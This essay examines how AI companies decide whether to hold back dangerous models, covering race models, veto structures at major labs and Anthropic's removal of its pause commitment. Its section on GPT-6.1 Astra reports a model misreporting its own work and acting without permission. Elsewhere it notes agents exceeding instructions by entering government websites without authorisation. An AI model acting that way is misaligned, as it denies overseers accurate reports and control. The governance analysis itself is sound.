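Critics object that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this about the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred too much to authority and so benefited from a push towards acting alone.

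Another objection is that institutions already correct for overconfidence. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, says that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. This seems right for a frontier AI company, since nobody outside has to approve a training run the way regulators approve a drug.

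### When rivals race

A lab's decision can affect the outcome even if someone else builds the system, because it may change how many precautions the winner takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

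A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

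Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

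More teams and more enmity raise the risk in this model, as does a lower µ, which makes skill matter less and cutting precautions matter more. Surprisingly, knowledge raises the risk too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to. However, extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that had no need to take risks.

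If one of five hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities drops out, the risk falls from 60% to 50%, although one of the others still wins. This result depends on the teams all drawing their capability from the same range and, in this case, choosing the same level of safety. If the team that left had been unusually careful, the risk could rise. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions always reduce speed and that the first AI decides everything, and they give no team the option of stopping.

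*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable pattern in which firms respond to their current positions. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

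A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same structure. If players must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and only safe play is stable when it is above about 92%. Between those values, either can last. The percentages depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, so they are not estimates for real AI development. But both models suggest that "someone else will" can be true partly because everyone believes it. In the middle range, if one lab convincingly holds back, its rival may do the same.

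The two race models differ on the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. In their 2026 model, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a large secret lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another over time. AI companies watch and respond to each other, so the 2026 model is a better guide on this point.

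### Technologies that people did not pursue

Holding back might delay a capability by decades even if, as some people think, every useful technology arrives eventually. Sandberg discusses one version of this view, Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, in *Differential Technology Development*. Under the conjecture, people will obtain every important capability that is possible, with no set date, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers completed most of it only in 1991. They could probably have built it with the precision available in Babbage's time.

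The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has surveyed technologies that looked valuable, and sometimes inevitable, but that people delayed or abandoned. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

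Maas found no single cause. Some decision-makers thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and others lost out in political infighting. In a few cases, the reason seems to have been concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. Only these few could count as forgoing a capability. Maas also noted that one actor could hold back more easily when development took a long time and brought no profit along the way, when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. AI has these features to a lesser degree or not at all.

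AI Impacts investigated three cases in more depth, including geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A taboo kept scientists from publishing on the idea until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke it. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Neither of the two outdoor experiments planned between 2010 and March 2023 took place. Without them, governments had too little evidence of safety to use the technology.

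Countries made very different choices about nuclear power. A companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), attributes the differences to politics, regulation and reactions to accidents. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because regulators kept tightening the rules. Italians voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its plants after Fukushima. Shutting half of the German plants is estimated to have cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and to have caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. France meanwhile got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy's refusal did not keep the technology from anyone else, although with fewer new plants worldwide, builders probably learned more slowly how to make them cheaply.

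The third case was vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* quotes an estimate that such trials would have brought COVID-19 vaccines one to eight months sooner. Researchers did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* attributes this mainly to the incentives of ethics boards. People blame a board for a trial that goes wrong but seldom for the deaths a forbidden trial might have prevented.

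It is doubtful that all three are cases of resisted temptation. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) thinks the main reason for doubt is that nobody knows who would have captured the value. Faster trials would have saved lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. A company is under less pressure to proceed when most of the benefits would go to other people than when it would be giving up its own revenue.

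A lab can't use either list to estimate how often restraint works, because neither counts the tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming and asking around, then picked promising ones. Maas was also looking for restraint. But the lists may also miss many cases of restraint because, as Maas points out, records are scarce.

In most of the AI Impacts cases, norms, voters or regulators restrained many actors at once. The cases are good evidence that a technology's arrival is not inevitable, but weak evidence that one lab can prevent it while its rivals remain free to build. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, and one body makes and enforces the decision. Frontier AI needs large data centres, but many companies and governments want it and no single body controls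 it.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab can finish a tool that finds and exploits software flaws. Software makers will take twelve months to fix the flaws, whatever the lab does. Until then, each month the tool is available does 10 units of harm and 4 units of good, a net loss of 6. If the lab holds back, a rival releases a similar tool after three months.

The world loses 12 × 6 = 72 units if the lab builds the tool and 9 × 6 = 54 if it holds back, so holding back is better. Making the lead longer or shorter changes the size of the advantage but not which choice is better. Building the tool would be better if it did more good than harm each month.

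Now suppose that the rival is less careful, and its tool does 13 units of harm a month, for a net loss of 9. If the lab releases first, however, the rival copies its safeguards and the harm stays at 10. Holding back now costs 9 × 9 = 81 units, against 72 for building. The table adds two variations:

| Assumption about the rival | Loss if the lab builds | Loss if it holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
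| As careful as the lab | 72 | 54 | Hold back |
| Less careful, but copies the lab's safeguards | 72 | 81 | Build |
| Less careful, and ignores the lab's safeguards | 99 | 81 | Hold back |
| Less careful, copies safeguards, but needs six months without the lab's work to learn from | 72 | 54 | Hold back |

If the rival is less careful, the answer depends on whether it would copy the lab's safeguards. If it would, holding back is better only when doing so delays the tool by more than four months. A lab that wants to build has a motive to believe that rivals will copy its safeguards. It can check this by looking at how many of them adopted the safeguards on its earlier releases.

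## Deciding who inside an AI company can say no

A company can carefully estimate what holding back would achieve and still go ahead, because the people who made the estimate may have no power to stop the project. The company also chooses most of the people who could stop a project. Reviewers have a veto only if the project cannot proceed without their agreement. If someone else can overrule them or proceed without consulting them, they are only advisers.

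The table gives a real example of each main kind of reviewer. Axon, in the last row, makes Tasers and police body cameras.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it sees | When it has a say | Power | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive: OpenAI's chief executive | The directors | Test results, planned safeguards, the review board's advice | Before each release | Decides | The directors |
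| Safety officer: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | The full risk report and reviewers' comments | When a risk report is ready, and before relevant training or release decisions | Decides with the chief executive | The directors, through their general authority |
| Internal review board: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Test results and planned safeguards | Before each release that could reach a capability threshold | Advises | The chief executive or a delegate |
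| Directors: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | What managers report and what it asks for | At major releases | Can delay a release | The full board |
| Outside ethics board: Axon's, 2018–2022 | The company | What the company brings to it | When the company chooses | Advises | The chief executive |

An executive can stop a project within hours, but also has to meet revenue targets and launch dates. A safety officer knows the evidence better, but usually works for that executive and may have a large stake in the company. Anthropic, for example, gave the safety officer job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in 2024. Directors have the strongest legal authority but the least time, and they depend on managers for information. Outsiders have the least to lose by objecting, but the company controls what they see.

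### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The company's experts first draft a risk report, which covers what its models can do, what safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining danger. Other employees then check the report for weak methods and missing evidence. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

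The two executives then send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the directors and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally after making the decision. Anthropic created the trust and gave it the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the procedure is stricter, and the directors and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic also judges that the danger from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

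An extra signature makes sense here because managers under commercial pressure have a strong motive to believe that someone else will build the system anyway. But the same two executives approve the report's reasoning, so they have a large say in whether the rivals' behaviour counts as a major part of the case.

Timing is a weakness of the procedure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model, so the directors may approve a report on models that customers are already using. Between reports, the safety officer must approve relevant training and release decisions, and the company must publish a discussion of any new public model that is significantly more capable than the last ones it assessed.

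Outside reviewers can criticise a report but cannot block it. Anthropic must use one only if the report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic (2026) says that in April 2026 it gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request such a review and the power to approve the reviewer.

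### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms. The group judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards, but it makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

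The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides on release and can accept whatever risk remains. Under the framework, these leaders can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an outside assessment of AI companies, urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board, in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member at first but left that September. The full board can also reverse management's decisions.

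When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions that made this oversight harder to remove. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions. The requirement gives directors a reason to refuse a profitable release, and it gives state officials some grounds to intervene if directors ignore it.

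OpenAI's newer rules leave the chief executive's role unchanged. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, prohibits deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It refers readers to the earlier framework for details of who decides.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, but it relies on others for its evidence, and it is harder to hold several teams responsible for a missing test than one.

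### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after a "corporate governance function" has accepted the case for its safety. The framework names three councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response to such a model, but it does not make any one of them responsible. Two of the councils belong to Google DeepMind, and senior managers have led both. The third belongs to Google. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found the lines of authority unclear and recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

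Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, is clearer about who decides. Staff must make a written case that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then approve or reject it. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company's internal auditors and directors oversee the process. As at OpenAI, managers can approve a release without the agreement of an independent body.

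### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the launch on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

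OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release. Press accounts do not identify who made the decision. Under the company's framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. The case shows that OpenAI's managers can accept an unwelcome test result, but it is weak evidence that the Safety Advisory Group could have stopped the model against their wishes.

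Several things made it easier to refuse. OpenAI already had a new model on sale, and a model that misreports its own work is both dangerous and a poor product. OpenAI was also under public pressure. Beaumont (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models the week before. The company had already disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

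According to Zeff, OpenAI decided to work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The refusal therefore applied to only one model.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's prior approval. Microsoft initially denied that the test had involved an OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

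Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, recounts that OpenAI's directors learned of this from an employee rather than from the company's managers. The employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the records, she found approval for only one.

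Episodes like these were part of why the directors lost trust in Altman, whom they dismissed in November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but it had told staff and investors very little about its reasons, and the company could not operate without its staff.

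### Two outside boards

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018, with experts in policing, law and technology. The board spent more than a year considering a drone that could fire a Taser, and in spring 2022 a majority voted against even a small trial with the police. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The board had never reviewed their use in schools, and members had pleaded with the company to pull back.

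The board's vote did not stop Smith from announcing the drone. Three days after the announcement, Axon paused the project, and nine members, a majority of the board, resigned. Public criticism, including from the company's own advisers, was much harder to ignore than the vote. But resignation can have this effect only once, because it leaves the company without the people who objected.

In March 2019, Google announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it could advise on anything.

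The council would have had little power, since Google could have ignored its advice. The dispute was about whom the company had chosen and whose views it seemed to endorse. An outside board needs members who have expertise and whom staff and the public consider legitimate, and a company that picks them all itself may misjudge whom others will accept.

### What makes a veto work

Reviewers have more influence before a company has made promises to customers. OpenAI's researchers had their results while the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra was still days or weeks away. The joint safety board considered the Indian test too late to protect the people who had used the model. An early review also has to cover internal use. In September 2026 OpenAI described an alignment test that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before the company's staff could use it. The previous month OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that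 did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Reviewers also need the original evidence. Toner discovered the missing approvals because she asked for the records rather than relying on Altman's account of them. Test results also helped the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, because they could show managers a comparison with the previous model and not just express unease. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with most staff, which lets employees who did not work on an assessment notice mistakes in it. OpenAI's employees can instead ask for a summary of the tests and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

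A reviewer's power also depends on what happens if nobody approves a release. At Microsoft and Google DeepMind, a model covered by the rules should stay unreleased until someone approves it. At OpenAI, the chief executive can proceed if the Safety Advisory Group stays silent, but not if the directors' committee orders a delay. A written rule may not be enough to prevent an unreviewed release. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models before release, but Microsoft had the model and could put it into Bing. A company could enforce the rule technically by keeping a model off customer-facing servers until the reviewers approve it.

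Employees are often the first to know when someone has skipped a review, so a veto depends partly on whether they can safely speak up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth, which left him free to talk about the Indian test. OpenAI dropped the threat after the news site Vox exposed it.

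Both companies now have formal channels for complaints about their safety frameworks. Anthropic offers anonymous reporting, promises protection from retaliation and gives its directors a quarterly report on complaints. If a complaint concerns the safety officer, at least one director must receive it. The company has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are more useful to an employee who reports a breach of procedure than to one who thinks managers followed every step and still made a dangerous decision.

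### The case against strong boards

Many managers would object that a board with a veto is too slow for an industry where rivals may be only weeks behind. A review can also delay safety improvements, because a new model may be harder to misuse than the old one. Reviews can badly overrun, as they did for the two bird flu projects that waited more than four years for permission.

A strong board may also answer to nobody. Employees and customers cannot vote its members out, and the members do not lose money when they block something useful. OpenAI's directors gave the public only a vague explanation for firing Altman, so it was hard to judge whether they were right.

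Another objection is that boards are cautious about the wrong things. They tend to fear harm that people will blame them for, like the ethics boards that opposed vaccine challenge trials during the pandemic. An AI company's board might block a model that produces embarrassing answers but give little attention to internal use, which outsiders rarely see. Smith could also argue that Axon's board undervalued the lives a drone might save by stopping a gunman without killing anyone.

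Good rules can limit the delay. A board can have a deadline, as Anthropic's outside reviewers do, and a faster procedure for emergencies, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. The company can also give reviewers evidence during training, so that they can start before the product is finished.

Chief executives also lack accountability when they overrule an adviser in private, because they do not have to explain the decision to anyone outside the company. If the review board must give its reasons in writing, and only the directors can overrule it, also in writing, both can later be held to what they wrote.

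A board that considers only danger will tend to refuse too much, so it should also have to estimate the harm done by delay. It should be able to veto a model only over a short list of severe harms, leaving ordinary product decisions to managers. In these cases, a company that wrongly delays a model can usually release it a few weeks later, but it cannot undo an attack that the model has helped someone carry out. This favours a temporary veto that the directors can extend or lift.

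### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to have internal safety teams, outside auditors and oversight by their directors. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) as the signatories, but not Microsoft.

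The Accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The companies had no official deadlines for the first two months. On 3 December, leaders of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by the directors would follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

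OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety staff and some form of internal review, so the outside auditors are probably the bigger change for them. The auditors' value will depend on their independence, because the companies choose and pay them. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers would be a reasonable minimum. They exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and favour organisations that do not depend on AI companies for all their income.

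Auditors working under a voluntary agreement cannot force a company to cancel a release, but they could compare each release with the records of who reviewed it, what evidence the reviewers had and who overruled them. This check could have found the missing approvals for GPT-4 before a director had to ask for them.

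## Promising in advance to stop at a danger threshold

Auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules, but the check's value depends on what the rules require. The strictest rule in a safety framework is a promise to stop if a model gains a dangerous capability before the right safeguards are ready.

### How the promise works

Under a policy of this kind, the company:

1. names a capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon;
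2. tests its models for that capability as it develops them;
3. lists the safeguards such a model would need, such as filters against misuse and better protection for the weights;
4. stops training or releasing the model if it reaches the threshold and the safeguards are missing.

Anthropic calls a promise to stop at a danger threshold an "if-then" commitment. In September 2023 it published the first policy built on such commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models that would need those levels of protection were still several generations away. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

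A company that promises early to stop at a danger threshold has less reason to play down the danger, because it has no finished model, launch date or waiting customers yet. Once the promise is public, breaking it damages the company's reputation, and employees who object can point to an agreed rule. The promise can also change what the company does long before it reaches any threshold, because staff have a reason to build a safeguard in time if a launch depends on it. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and reports that it led the company to develop stronger safeguards.

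A company that promises in advance to stop at a danger threshold has to guess, perhaps years ahead, which capabilities will matter, how to measure them and which safeguards will be possible. If it guesses badly, managers may have good reasons to change the promise just when it is supposed to bind them. Outsiders will then find it hard to tell whether the change is justified or just convenient for the company.

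### The pause clause and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model were about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

The promise had an exception from the start. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to prevent it. In October 2024, the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, it promised to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

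The change was larger than it looked, because a developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe would be very rare, while competitors with weaker safeguards are common. Many people still believed the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What reaching a threshold has led to

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have stopped a training run because a threshold in its policy required it. The closest case is probably OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks later that year, but not under its pause clause, which it had already removed.

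Thresholds have led to better safeguards, however. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons. The main addition was a set of classifiers, AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened the security of the model weights, and it pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It described the cost as reasonable, and some other developers have since introduced similar classifiers.

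The ASL-3 case is good evidence that a threshold can lead a company to build a safeguard it can build and afford. It is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it couldn't build or afford the safeguard and could keep its promise only by stopping.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The main reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

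The company gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to convince anyone. US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. RAND, a research institute, had written that its top standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

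The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 protections, publishing regular risk reports and setting public but nonbinding goals for safety. The policy now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to resist most state hackers, and that developers make a strong argument that their most capable models will not cause a catastrophe.

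Anthropic replaced the pause clause with three commitments that bind it only if its rivals are in a particular position. They remain in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
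|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
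| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances. The current text says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That leaves the decision to managers' judgement at the time, which a threshold promise was meant to avoid.

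A lab that commits to stop only if its rivals do too gives them some reason to hold back, because it will match their restraint. If it promised to stop regardless, a rival would learn that it may be able to take the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's race models, restraint could last at intermediate levels of risk if each firm expected the other to hold back.

The difficulty is that Anthropic would have to know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are and how well those competitors protect them. Companies, including Anthropic, guard this information closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it might help other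 developers go faster. A rival that wanted to make its own restraint depend on Anthropic's would face the same problem.

### One model under the old policy and the new

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, the safeguards will not be ready for many months, and a less careful rival is two months behind.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic has to stop unless it uses the exception. It probably can, because a rival two months from the threshold is on track to pass it imminently and lacks equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then continue with weaker protection while urging the government to regulate. The 2023 exception was narrower, and a merely careless rival would not have been enough to justify using it.

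Under version 3.4, Anthropic has no duty to stop. It lacks the clear lead that would require a delay, and its promise to match competitors' protection doesn't apply because the rival's protections are too weak. Anthropic would still have to carry out its plans for better security and monitoring and publish an analysis of the model's risks. If it relied heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar dangers anyway, its directors and trustees would also have to approve the risk report.

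The answer changes with the rival:

| Rival | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months behind, weak safeguards | Stop, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No duty to stop |
| Two months behind, strong safeguards | Stop | Stop until its protection is as good as the rival's |
| Years behind | Stop | Stop until the risk is contained or the lead has gone |

In the original example, a management determined to continue could have done so under either version, but the old one required it to claim an exception. The new one doesn't, so anyone inside the company who wanted to stop would now have to win the whole argument for stopping.

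The new policy is weakest in a close race against a careless rival, which is the kind of race Anthropic expects. In the policy's defence, stopping would probably achieve least in such a race, because Anthropic's lead is only two months and the less careful company would then overtake it.

### Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise

Critics can point out that a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping has become hard, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a lower AI-research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version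 3.0 of its policy dropped the threshold and the obligation, and kept only a higher threshold.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke commitments that many people had relied on in making important decisions. People who remember those commitments have less reason to trust the ones Anthropic makes now.

Williams and Freund add that the pause had value as a signal, because a company that gives up revenue shows governments that it believes the danger is real. A company that reports that the risk is unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead will get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that if the real obstacle is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

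The threshold that Anthropic kept is meant to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The company also hopes to achieve this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

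On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organised a public statement centred on this contradiction. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from a safety community that Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. The signatories probably did not agree on a remedy, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster.

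Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because a promise that nobody intends to keep misleads the public.

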